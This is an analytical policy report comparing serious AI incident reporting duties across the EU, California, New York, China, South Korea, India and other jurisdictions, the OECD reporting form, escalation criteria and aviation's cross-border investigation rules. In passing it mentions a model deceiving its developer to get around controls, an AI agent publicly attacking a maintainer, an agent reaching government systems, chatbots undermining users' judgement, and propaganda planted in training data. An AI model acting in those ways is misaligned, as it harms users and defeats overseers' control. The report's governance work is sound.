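| California, SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Mainly catastrophic harm, with some exceptions | Yes, the law sets no limit on place |
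| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large frontier developer | State oversight office | 72 hours | Largely as in California | Probably, if the model also operates in New York |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules (in force) | Network operator in China | Usually the provincial cyberspace authority | 4 hours for most operators; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Larger cybersecurity incidents | Unclear |
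| South Korea, financial AI guidelines (voluntary) | Financial company | Financial supervisor | Immediately | AI incident that could threaten the financial system | Unclear |
| India, 2026 intermediary rules (in force) | Online intermediary | The appropriate authority | None stated | Material involving an offence that another law requires people to report | Depends on the other law |

### Europe's duty to tell the country of harm

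Article 73 of the EU AI Act comes closest to giving the victim's country a right to be told of an incident. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, in the member state where the incident occurred. It must report once it has established that its system probably contributed, and in any case by a deadline that runs from the day it learns of the incident. It may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect the evidence.

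A provider that sells software online may not know where its victims were. If the exact location is unknown, the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) uses the deployer's business location instead. A death in Lyon linked to a service run from Dublin could therefore be reported only in Ireland.

A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The draft interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within that time, its reporting duties pass to the deployer. This would help when the provider is abroad and ignores messages, although a small deployer may be unable to explain what went wrong in someone else's system.

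The draft guidance interprets the threshold broadly for injuries. A condition that puts someone in hospital can count as serious harm, and so can an indirect injury, such as one that results when an AI system misreads a scan and misleads a doctor. The threshold for fundamental rights is much stricter and covers only significant interference on a large scale. A credit system that rejects everyone from certain neighbourhoods would qualify, but one that wrongly refuses a single customer probably would not.

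The duty to report serious incidents under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act has no effect yet. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (September 2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act to postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The amendments did not postpone Article 73 itself, but it covers only providers of high-risk systems, so it has no effect until those rules do. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the same later dates for incident reporting in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*.

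The rules don't apply to a high-risk system that is already on the market when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design might never have to report an incident under Article 73.

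### Reports to the AI Office

Article 55 already applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them.

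The Act requires these providers to report "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The general-purpose AI code of practice, a set of voluntary commitments that companies can use to demonstrate compliance, sets specific deadlines. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives deadlines of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The code allows ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health.

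According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a company updates the authorities every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then sends a final report within 60 days. The company must describe the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in them, the root cause and any corrective action. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that the company must give this information to the best of its knowledge, starting with the dates on which the incident began and ended. The code has no separate entry for the country where the harm occurred, so the AI Office may have to infer it from the description of the people affected.

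Developers often can't see what happens to the people who use a product built on their model. The code therefore requires its signatories to monitor outside sources, such as news reports and incident databases, and to give users and downstream companies a way to report problems. This should help developers learn about harm abroad, but only if someone connects the harm to the right model.

Many of the incidents described earlier would trigger neither EU duty. The Belgian man who died after talking to the chatbot Eliza was using a companion app, which is not in itself a high-risk system under the Act. GPT-J, the model behind it, was far too small to fall under the Act's presumption of systemic risk. If the same death occurred in 2028, the company might still not have to report it under either article.

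### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". As Gomez, Harré and colleagues explain in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026), the law's main threshold is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys property worth over $1 billion. The model must also have contributed in one of several listed ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

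Some smaller events count too, for example if a developer loses control of a model and someone is hurt. Even if no one is hurt, an incident counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

SB 53 does not require the victims to be in the United States. A Californian developer whose model contributed to a cyberattack that killed 60 people in Nairobi would have to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 would not require it to tell Kenya unless Kenyan authorities were the appropriate ones to warn about an imminent danger to life. The standard report covers the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model, but it does not specifically have to name the country where the harm occurred.

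New York's RAISE Act creates no duty until it takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's definitions, but it gives large developers 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of California's 15 days. The shorter deadline will help New York officials react sooner, but foreign governments will depend on those officials to pass the warning on.

### China, South Korea and India

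China has no general requirement to report serious AI incidents. Its cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, require network operators to report larger incidents, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal data. These rules could cover an AI agent that breaks into a database, but they are a poor fit for a chatbot that encourages a suicide. Separate rules from 2023 require providers of public generative AI services to report illegal content they discover. Those rules don't apply to services offered only outside mainland China, so they might not require a Chinese company to report illegal content from an app it sells only in Africa.

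South Korea's AI Basic Act places binding duties on developers of powerful models, but neither the act nor its enforcement decree creates a channel for reporting serious incidents. Under voluntary guidelines that carry no penalty, financial companies should immediately report any AI incident that threatens, or could threaten, the wider financial system. This provision can apply before any harm has occurred, whereas the EU and Californian duties mostly require harm first. In summer 2026, the government was consulting on a notice that might partly fill the reporting gap for the most powerful models.

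In India, the binding duty to report falls on online intermediaries, such as social media platforms, and covers material connected to an offence that another law already requires people to report. A platform that fails to act can lose its legal protection for what users post. The duty has no deadline and does not apply to the company that built the model. Indian cybersecurity guidelines set a six-hour reporting limit for some AI-related incidents, but they are not binding law by themselves.

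### What twenty other jurisdictions require

The Korean and Indian findings come from Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They use "middle powers" to mean places that host no developer of frontier models but still influence how people use and regulate them. The sample is the EU as a whole and nineteen countries, including France, Kenya and South Korea but not the United States or China.

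The researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites for laws, guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026. They broke each relevant document into individual provisions and recorded who owed each duty, to whom and with what legal force. They recorded a provision as absent only after completing the search and consulting an outside expert about their results. They used AI to help extract much of the material. The study excludes military rules and court judgments.

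Eight jurisdictions had no provision requiring anyone to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI:

- Canada
- Chile
- Nigeria
- Peru
- South Africa
- Switzerland
- Taiwan
- United Arab Emirates

France and Germany have none of their own either, but EU law applies there. Kenya is not on the list because it promised a reporting channel in its 2025 strategy, although the channel did not exist when the researchers finished and Kenya's AI bill was still in committee.

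The study looked for rules aimed at general-purpose AI, so a company in one of the eight may still have to report a data breach or a faulty medical device under older laws. But those laws apply only in specific circumstances, and they may not cover a death after a conversation with a chatbot. The list may also change quickly. Australia had only two relevant provisions in the study, but in November, after OpenAI's agent reached government systems there, it decided to require AI incident reporting.

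Existing reporting duties are often weak. Schwab and colleagues found 27 reporting provisions, 19 of which state no consequence for failing to report. They count three binding duties on AI providers as in force, all from EU law. Two of these concern high-risk systems and have no practical effect yet, so only Article 55 operates in December 2026.

The most important finding for cross-border incidents is that every duty requires a single organisation to report only on what it controls. A developer reports on its model, a deployer on its service and a public body on itself. Nobody, including the authorities in the sample, has to combine these reports. If one model gave the same dangerous advice through ten apps in ten countries, each app company might see one injury and treat it as an isolated mistake.

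Limiting duties in this way is reasonable because a company can't fairly be punished for failing to report something it had no means of knowing. But current arrangements lack a public body that receives reports from both the developer and the deployer and compares them.

### An American model, an Irish app and deaths in two countries

In a hypothetical case, an Irish company sells an app that people in France and Kenya use to call an ambulance. The app uses a Californian developer's model to rank calls by urgency. It wrongly ranks several calls as minor, and two people die in France and three in Kenya.

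The Irish company is the deployer in the sense used here, but under the EU Act it would be the provider of the app. Sorting emergency calls is one of the Act's high-risk uses. We assume that the model counts as a systemic risk, that both companies know about all five deaths, and that the app is not also a medical device, because other reporting rules would apply if it were. For the right-hand column, we also assume that the Irish company launched the app after the high-risk rules took effect.

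| Report | December 2026 | After 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Californian developer to the AI Office | Due without undue delay, or within 10 days under the code | The same |
| Irish company to the French authority | Not due | Due within 10 days |
| French authority to the European Commission | Not due | Due immediately |
| Irish company to the Irish authority | Not due | Not due, as the deaths were not in Ireland |
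| Californian developer to California | Not due, as the harm is below the threshold | The same |
| Californian developer to New York | Not due, as the law is not in force | Not due, as the harm is below the threshold |
| Either company to Kenya | No AI-specific duty | None, unless Kenya adopts one |

In December 2026, only one report is due, to the AI Office in Brussels. French authorities may learn of the two deaths in France from that office, since Article 55 requires reports to national authorities only "as appropriate". From December 2027, they would receive their own report.

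Kenya has the most deaths but receives no report in either column. The EU rules for high-risk systems require incident reports only to authorities in member states. The developer's report to the AI Office might mention the Kenyan deaths, because the definition of a serious incident does not say where the victim must be. But the developer could argue that the Act is concerned with risks in the EU and leave the deaths out. Kenyan officials would probably have to learn of the incident from families, hospitals or journalists, who might know the name of the app but not which model it uses.

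Even if 60 people had died in Kenya, the developer could still argue that California's law did not require a report, because badly ranked calls are not one of the dangers it lists or because each call was a separate incident.

France might also not receive a report directly if the Californian developer ran the app itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, a provider that builds both the model and the high-risk system reports to the AI Office instead of the national authority. The same applies to high-risk AI built into a very large online platform. The AI Office must then promptly inform the member state where the provider or its legal representative is. If the developer's representative were in Dublin, the Irish authority would be entitled to hear about two deaths in France, but the French authority would have no such guarantee.

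### What authorities may pass on

Inside the EU, the authorities that enforce the AI Act can share information fairly freely. National authorities must tell the Commission about every serious incident reported to them, even if they take no action. If a national authority can't complete an investigation of a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office for help. According to the European Commission's page, the office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. In the ambulance case, such a request could let French investigators see how the Californian developer had tested its model.

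The rules on warning other countries are less developed. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 contains only an unfinished note about an alert system for other market authorities.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect confidential information, including trade secrets and source code. They may share it with regulators outside the EU where necessary, but only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The EU and Kenya have no publicly known arrangement of this kind for AI incidents. Without one, French authorities could not simply send Kenyan regulators the developer's test results.

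California also restricts access to incident reports. Reports under SB 53 are exempt from the state's public records law. The statute lets officials share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and suitable state agencies, but does not list foreign governments. Before sharing a report, officials must weigh risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

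Companies have legitimate reasons to want this protection. A report may describe a weakness that others could exploit, and a company that expects its report to leak may disclose as little as the law allows. But a warning can be useful without containing secrets. Without revealing how the model works, French officials could probably warn Kenyan officials that a named app had misjudged emergency calls and that people should stop relying on it. The Irish company could also send that warning itself.

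## How do international reporting proposals record who was responsible, and where?

The OECD's international template for reporting AI incidents has one optional text box for the names of the developer and deployer, and an optional list of countries where the incident occurred. It has no field for the country of either company. Proposals for passing reports between governments also concentrate on what happened and how serious it was. Some deliberately leave out responsibility, because companies tend to disclose less when a report could expose them to a lawsuit.

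### How the OECD chose its questions

Perset and colleagues published the template, called the common reporting framework, in February 2025. They began with four existing tools: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal for product recalls, its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the independent AI Incident Database. Together these contained 88 criteria for describing a system, a product or an incident. The team kept ten that appeared in at least three of the tools and added 19 to fill gaps, for example on training data or the amount of harm.

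Only seven of the resulting 29 criteria are mandatory:

- a title;
- a description of the incident;
- how the AI system relates to it;
- who is submitting the report;
- supporting material;
- severity;
- the type of harm.

The OECD's proposal makes the date, country, product and companies optional, so a valid report must identify the person who submits it but need not name the company whose product was involved. The country where the incident occurred is one of the ten criteria that most of the source tools share, so the OECD had ample precedent for requiring it.

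Criterion 6 lets the submitter tick one or more countries "where incident occurred" but does not define the phrase. In the case of the man who died after talking to the chatbot Eliza, one submitter might tick only Belgium, where he was, while another might also tick the United States, where the company ran the app. A researcher who saw both countries ticked could not tell whether people had been harmed in both.

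Criterion 9 is a single text box for the organisations that "developed and/or deployed" the system. "Chai Research, EleutherAI" would be a complete answer, but it wouldn't show which trained the original model and which offered the app to the public.

### What the form records about the cause

The mandatory question about the AI system's role in the incident comes closest to recording responsibility. The submitter can tick several of six possible links between the system and the incident, and explain each one. The examples below are adapted to the kinds of cases discussed earlier.

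| Link | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | The system malfunctioned or gave a wrong output, and this was the main reason for the incident | An app ranks a heart attack as a minor call |
| Contributing factor | The system played a secondary part | A chatbot deepens a user's existing despair |
| Failure to act | The system missed something it should have caught | A fraud detector overlooks a theft |
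| Overreliance or intentional misuse | Someone trusted the system too much or used it to do harm | A boy makes a fake nude picture of a classmate |
| Human error | A developer, operator or user made a mistake | A company sets up a medical chatbot wrongly |
| Failure to comply with the law | The system worked as intended but broke a law | A company collects photographs of faces unlawfully |

The category "human error" covers mistakes by the developer, the operator and the user. Only the written explanation can distinguish them, and most victims could not supply one. The last link also depends on which country's law applies. Clearview AI, for example, has spent years disputing whether British data protection law covers it. The form has no field for the country whose law the submitter has in mind.

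The form also has no way to mark how certain a claim is. Someone who ticks "direct cause" may be relying on a court's finding, a company's admission or a suspicion. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents by people who run that database, concludes that uncertainty is unavoidable, whether about the cause, the extent of the harm or the technical details of the system. The database's classification scheme therefore lets editors label a causal claim as known, likely or disputed. A similar label on the OECD form would help readers distinguish allegations from findings.

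### Why the OECD kept the form short

The OECD wants anyone to be able to report an incident, including people who know nothing about the supply chain. The parents of a child with a talking toy may know the seller's name from the box but not whose model the toy uses. If the form required the developer's name, they might give up or guess.

Perset and colleagues add that having few mandatory questions makes reporting simpler. They designed the framework to complement national rules, so each country can require more information. They also expect differences between countries' reports to help show how people in different places perceive incidents. OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* similarly argues for a consistent form that can fit different legal systems.

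These are good reasons for making the fields optional, but not for putting the developer and the deployer in the same field. Separate fields for each company's name, role and country would add no work for anyone who left them blank. The OECD warns that aligning national systems after they are running would be "costly and inefficient", which is another reason to separate the roles now.

The OECD planned to test the form by letting people submit incidents to its monitor. In 2025, *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* described the submission process as "currently being developed", and no launch is publicly known. In early December 2026, the monitor's live list contained about 19,660 incidents and hazards, all drawn from news coverage, so it is too early to know how often people would fill in the form's optional fields.

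### The Grok case on the OECD form

A careful person could report the sexualised images made with Grok like this.

| Field | Possible entry | What the entry leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the system (mandatory) | Direct cause; intentional misuse | How much responsibility lies with the users and how much with the companies |
| Severity (mandatory) | Serious incident | Whether this rates one image or millions |
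| Harm type (mandatory) | Psychological; reputational; fundamental rights | Which harm occurred in which country |
| Countries (optional) | Countries with known victims | Where the companies and the users were |
| System (optional) | Grok | Whether people used it on X or in its own app |
| Organisations (optional) | xAI, X Corp., XIUC | What each company did and where it is based |
| People affected (optional) | Children; general public | That most of the victims were women |
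| Action taken (optional) | Limits on image editing, January 2026 | Which company acted and whether the limits worked |

The companies told the Amsterdam court that users make the images, which would fit the form's "intentional misuse" option. The claimants' view that Grok is at fault would fit "direct cause". The submitter can tick both, but then the form does not show how the two causes relate.

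The most damaging loss of detail is in the entry for organisations, which would read "xAI, X Corp., XIUC". The Amsterdam judge needed separate grounds for jurisdiction over each of the three companies, and Ofcom could investigate XIUC over such images but not xAI. A regulator reading the entry would have to work out again who has jurisdiction over each company.

The form would need to record each company's country at the time of the incident. The mandatory description could contain every missing fact, but free text is hard to count across thousands of reports. A reader could look up the companies' addresses, but an address found later may not be the one the company had then. Chai moved from England to California in 2022, and xAI has changed its name since January.

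### What the two databases record

The AI Incident Database is better at recording who was involved, and the OECD monitor at recording where an incident occurred.

| Information | OECD form | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Optional, in a shared text box | Separate field | No listed field |
| Deployer | Optional, in the same box | Separate field | No listed field |
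| People harmed | Optional categories | Separate field | Categories |
| Country of the incident | Optional list | None in the basic entry | One of the standard fields |
| Country of each company | None | None in the basic entry | None |

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and human editors review each incident before adding it. The database's *Apps and Summaries* page links to a separate list of entities. Editors can then describe an incident in more detail with two classification schemes. One, from the research centre CSET, has 70 criteria, including the organisations, dates and locations involved. The other has 18 criteria about what the system was for, how it worked and why it failed. The CSET scheme could help researchers locate incidents, but a general location does not give each company's home country.

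According to the OECD, its monitor has used OpenAI's o3-mini to supply the title, summary, harm type, severity and country for each event. An entry from 5 December 2026, about a student accused of cheating with AI in a South Korean school exam, lists Korea as the country. That label fits the place of the exam, but it would be the same wherever the AI came from.

Automation lets the monitor cover far more events than volunteers could review by hand. But mistakes in news stories can also pass into the data, as in the entry that wrongly linked Eliza to ChatGPT. The OECD has so far used the data mainly to follow subjects in the news. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks.

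### When a government should involve other countries

A government that learns of an incident has to decide whether to escalate it from national handling to international coordination. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, which Francesca Gomez and colleagues published in April 2026, proposes a flowchart with three possible outcomes for this decision. "Escalate" calls for an international response, "alert" for a warning or an offer of help, and "discard" for no international action.

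The team studied European and Californian rules, along with incident systems in other industries, and settled on eight criteria:

1. Was AI a cause, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Is the system within the framework's scope?
3. Does the incident need immediate escalation because it involves help with weapons of mass destruction, stolen model weights or a developer's loss of control?
4. Does it share a root cause with other incidents?
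5. Has it caused severe or catastrophic harm?
6. Does stopping its spread across borders require international coordination?
7. Does permanent harm in one country have consequences in others?
8. Was it a near miss that reveals a weakness other systems may share?

Harm at either of the top two levels of a five-level scale leads to escalation even if all of it occurred in one country. The team considered 27 possible criteria before choosing its final set, and none was the location of the developer or the deployer. It rejected intent as a criterion because assessors rarely know at first what the person behind an incident intended, and they can decide without knowing this whether countries need to cooperate.

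*Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, a shorter version of the work, presents the same test results. It differs mainly in its critique of existing laws, where it identifies four design flaws and the longer version identifies three.

### How the cross-border criteria work

Under Criterion 6, an incident escalates if harm is confirmed in at least two jurisdictions. If not, the assessor asks whether the harm is still spreading, whether it could spread across a border and whether containing it would require action in another jurisdiction. If all three answers are yes, the incident also escalates. If no foreign action is needed, spreading harm leads to escalation if it is irreversible and otherwise to an alert.

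Suppose the man in Lisbon who took a dangerous dose of medicine on a chatbot's advice recovered, so that the harm was "substantial", one level below severe. The developer is in Toronto and the deployer in Seoul, but all the confirmed harm is in Portugal. His case therefore fails the first test in criterion 6, which is based on the number of places where people were harmed, regardless of where the companies are.

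If the app is still giving the same advice to people in Spain and France, stopping it requires action in Seoul or Toronto, so the case escalates. If the Seoul company has already corrected the fault, the harm is no longer spreading and criterion 6 does not apply. The case could still produce an alert if the man narrowly escaped death and other companies' systems might have the same fault. Otherwise the framework would discard it, and Portugal would have to pursue both companies without international help.

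Criterion 7 deals with incidents that have stopped spreading but left permanent damage. The assessor considers whether someone can halt the harm, regain control of the system, restore the technology, and return the wider society to its earlier state. For each stage, the assessor rates how much of the change is irreversible from 0 to 1, starting with the worst plausible estimate. The incident escalates only if the permanent damage also affects another country. A model contaminated with propaganda might meet this test if people in several countries depended on it, even after its developer had blocked the source.

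Gomez and colleagues come closest to addressing the three-country problem in a finding about systems of several interacting AI agents. They observe that an incident's cause may be in a different jurisdiction from where it is detected. They recommend that reports record causes further up the chain and that countries agree in advance how to cooperate in such cases. The same advice would apply to an ordinary chatbot with a foreign developer.

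### The ten test incidents

The team applied the criteria to ten incidents, then varied details such as the number of countries affected to see when the outcome would change.

| Incident | Result | Relevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code | Escalate | Targets in several countries |
| Sexualised images made with Grok | Escalate | Investigations in twelve jurisdictions |
| Exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Researchers found the flaw before serious harm |
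| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Users' countries mostly unknown |
| AI agent's public attack on a software maintainer | Alert | Operator and model unidentified |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | AI involvement unconfirmed |
| Israeli military's AI targeting | Discard | Military use excluded |
| OpenAI's failure to alert police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting | Discard | AI judged a possible warning channel, not a cause |
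| Influence campaign linked to Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Several incidents grouped together |
| Propaganda planted in AI training data by the Pravda network | Escalate | Ten chatbots repeated its claims 33% of the time in an audit |

The team reported that the framework worked best on sudden events with an identifiable AI cause, and less well on harm that builds up gradually. Investigations in twelve jurisdictions gave the assessors firm evidence that the Grok case had crossed borders. The psychological harm from chatbots was harder to assign to particular countries, because OpenAI's figures for affected users are worldwide totals and most confirmed cases came from American reporting.

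Some of the results are less certain than the table suggests. In one passage, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* attributes the Grok result to the combined severity of millions of images. In another, it rates the harm below severe in every category and attributes the result to the harm's spread across borders. The paper also calls the severity test "essentially non-functional" for manipulation and psychological harm. The Grok outcome is the same for either reason, but a government using the framework would need to know which one counted.

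The team discarded the case of the Israeli targeting systems because of a military exclusion, although the description of criterion 2 proposes no excluded subjects. It estimated the systems' severity at the highest level, so the case would have been escalated without the exclusion. The exclusion matters for three-country incidents because the clearest known example, the Israeli military's reported use of Microsoft's services, is also military. The team asks whether the framework should refer such cases elsewhere or at least record them.

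The Tumbler Ridge result is also open to dispute, because no court has decided the claims against OpenAI. When a cause is uncertain, the framework has the assessor keep the incident under review while gathering evidence. An assessor who took the allegations seriously enough could have kept the case open.

In this desk exercise, the same people designed the criteria, chose the incidents, looked for difficult cases and judged the answers, knowing what had happened later. They mostly lacked the developers' internal records. The two Russian cases share an entry in the AI Incident Database, so they are not fully independent tests. The exercise can reveal contradictions and missing information, but not how often officials would reach the same answer under pressure. The team acknowledges that other assessors might decide differently and recommends exercises with governments, companies and other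 participants.

### The critique of European and Californian thresholds

Existing laws often require a report only after harm is confirmed. California's SB 53, for example, requires a report of stolen model weights only if the theft results in death or injury. But a developer may notice the theft and never learn that the thief used the model to injure someone abroad, while the people who see the injury can't trace its origin. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry". They would escalate such a theft immediately, though some alarms would be false and governments might start to ignore them.

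The laws also mostly assess incidents one at a time, so a fake nude might fall below the threshold even if it is one of millions that together are a serious problem. The team proposes grouping incidents that share a model, a type of behaviour or a way of using AI. A company can match incidents from its own model, but finding the same behaviour in several companies' products requires a central body with access to all their reports.

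Some thresholds are too vague to apply quickly. Under the EU AI Act, an incident can be serious because it breaches obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights". A company would have to identify those obligations and judge whether it had breached them before deciding whether to report. California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries is easier to apply but would not cover a faulty app that killed ten people in each of four countries. Measurable signs agreed in advance could make the EU threshold easier to apply, although some violations of rights cannot be quantified.

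The shorter version also covers harm that never stops. Anthropic researchers studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found severe potential to undermine users' judgement or grasp of reality in fewer than one in 1,000, and mild forms in about one in 50 to one in 70. If an assessor treated this as a single spreading incident, it would remain escalated forever. Gomez and colleagues suggest escalating when the rate rises sharply above an agreed baseline. Gomez and Machado add in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that governments first need to establish who can observe each stage of an incident and when.

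### Who would receive the reports

Gomez and colleagues do not specify which institution would run their flowchart. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* discusses institutions in more detail. The nonprofit, which works on AI governance, held a closed meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries in London in December 2025, as part of its Athens Roundtable. The recommendations had notable support among the participants, but not consensus.

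The participants discussed incidents in which the harm, the model's developer and the computing infrastructure are in three different countries. They proposed shared incident collections run or encouraged by multilateral institutions, and secure channels for incidents that affect several jurisdictions. They wanted the OECD form to be part of this system, and they wanted countries to connect their own systems rather than adopt identical laws.

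They gave a technical role to the international group of government AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network would help write reporting standards and common procedures for sharing information. Its institutes mostly advise governments and test models, often with companies' voluntary cooperation. They generally can't fine a company or order it to change a product, and participants feared that such powers would damage that cooperation.

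*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), published by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, proposes linking existing databases and naming specialist contact points in each country. Its suggested common fields cover the incident description, the systems involved, and the type and severity of harm, but not the responsible companies or their countries. A separate proposal calls for channels to trace responsibility across borders and resolve disputes, but does not specify who would run them.

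The organisation also used public information to assess 24 countries. About a quarter had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and fewer than 30% had them for cross-border warnings and joint exercises. This suggests that many national contact points would have little to pass on at first, although the sample was not meant to represent the world.

Neither document names a United Nations body to receive incident reports. The World Internet Conference gives the UN a role in training, technical support and international discussion, including the Global Dialogue on AI Governance held in Geneva in July 2026.

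| Proposal | Recipient | Facts or responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| OECD form | National authorities and eventually the OECD monitor | Facts, with optional company names |
| Gomez and colleagues' flowchart | Not specified | Facts used to judge urgency |
| Athens Roundtable's shared collections | Multilateral institutions, not named | Facts |
| Network of AI institutes | No reports; it would develop standards and procedures | Facts, without enforcement |
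| World Internet Conference's linked systems | National databases and contact points | Facts, with separate channels for responsibility |
| UN role described by the World Internet Conference | No reports | Neither |

### The case for keeping blame out of reports

A company that discloses an incident risks lawsuits, investigations and damage to its reputation. Participants at The Future Society's meeting warned that punitive rules could discourage disclosure. Purely mandatory systems might produce poor reports that companies write only to comply, while voluntary ones might miss the most serious cases. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, treats whether reporters are anonymous and whether reports go to a regulator or another government agency as important design decisions.

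The Athens participants suggested that trusted intermediaries collect sensitive reports from companies and governments and share them in anonymous or combined form. Companies could then learn from a competitor's mistake without using it in court or in advertising. This fits the OECD's stated purpose for international reporting, to let companies and policymakers learn from incidents elsewhere.

Early judgements about fault are also likely to be wrong. The EU's code of practice gives a model developer ten days to report a death, but it took more than a year for the Belgian complaint against Chai to even lead to an investigation. A false accusation in a shared database could harm a company and distract investigators from the company responsible.

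A report can name the developer and the deployer without blaming either. It can state that one company trained the model, another ran the app and the cause is unknown. Without those names, a warning may be useless to the people who need it most. An anonymous account of the ambulance app's failure would help other developers improve their products, but a hospital in Nairobi would not learn from it which product to stop using.

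A reporting system could give authorities the names and countries in confidence and send competitors an anonymous version. Confidentiality laws would have to permit this, and companies would need to know when an authority could use the report against them.

A public register could supply some of this information. The Athens participants recommended that governments require one for AI in high-stakes fields, listing each system's developer, deployer, intended use and history of changes. An incident report could then stay short by citing the register entry. The register would help less with companion chatbots if the law did not count them as high-stakes, and the people behind ClothOff would be unlikely to register it. The participants also wanted laws to set minimum duties for each company in the supply chain.

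## How do aviation and public health divide an event between countries?

When an airliner crashes abroad, international rules already determine which country investigates, which others it must notify and which may send experts. In public health, governments report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), which can warn other countries. Under rules like aviation's, Belgium would have had to notify the United States of the Chai user's death, and the United States would have had to share what it knew. But both systems depend on governments, which sometimes report late or dispute the cause.

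### Five roles in an air accident

Aviation's rules for investigating accidents and incidents are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, a 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The current edition is *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation. Annex 13 gives roles to up to five states. The right-hand column shows which states held them when an Azerbaijani airliner crashed near Aktau, Kazakhstan, in December 2024.

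| Role | Which state holds it | Aktau crash |
|---|---|---|
| State of occurrence | The one where the accident happened | Kazakhstan |
| State of registry | The one whose register lists the aircraft | Azerbaijan |
| State of the operator | The one where the airline has its principal place of business | Azerbaijan |
| State of design | The one with jurisdiction over the aircraft's designer | Brazil |
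| State of manufacture | The one with jurisdiction over the company that assembled it | Brazil |

The state of occurrence leads the investigation but can delegate all or part of it. It must notify the other four states as quickly as possible, as well as ICAO if the aircraft is a jet or weighs more than 2,250 kg. The notice includes the aircraft's manufacturer, model, owner and operator, and the state must not delay it because some details are missing. The OECD's form for AI incidents makes the equivalent facts optional.

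The other states must then send any relevant information they have about the aircraft and crew. Each may appoint an accredited representative, who can examine the wreckage, see all relevant evidence and join the discussion of causes. The representative can bring advisers from the airline or the manufacturer. According to the AAIB, Britain's air accident investigation agency, the states where the engines were designed or built can also take part. A state whose citizens died or were seriously injured has weaker rights. Its expert may visit the site, follow the investigation's progress and receive the facts cleared for publication.

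If the state of occurrence neither investigates nor delegates, the other states involved may ask to take over, starting with the state of registry. A state that gets no reply within 30 days should investigate with whatever information it has, but this gives it no right to enter the country or see the wreckage.

Before publishing, the investigators send a draft to the participating states, which have 30 days to comment, or 60 if they ask for more time. Comments that the investigators don't accept go into an appendix, as IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026) explains. The investigators should publish the final report within twelve months if possible. If they don't, they must publish a progress statement on each anniversary. An authority that receives a safety recommendation has 90 days to state what it will do, or why it will do nothing.

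### How the Aktau investigation went

On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines flight from Baku to Grozny, in Russia, crashed near Aktau, in Kazakhstan. Of the 67 people on board, 38 died. Kazakhstan set up an investigating commission the next day. Brazilian investigators and staff from Embraer, the aircraft's manufacturer, flew to the site, according to Orda.kz's *Aqtau Plane Crash*. Azerbaijani officials inspected the wreckage and helped read the flight recorders at a laboratory in Brazil.

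Russia also had an accredited representative, although it held none of the five roles. It probably qualified under a rule that admits any state that supplies information, facilities or experts on request.

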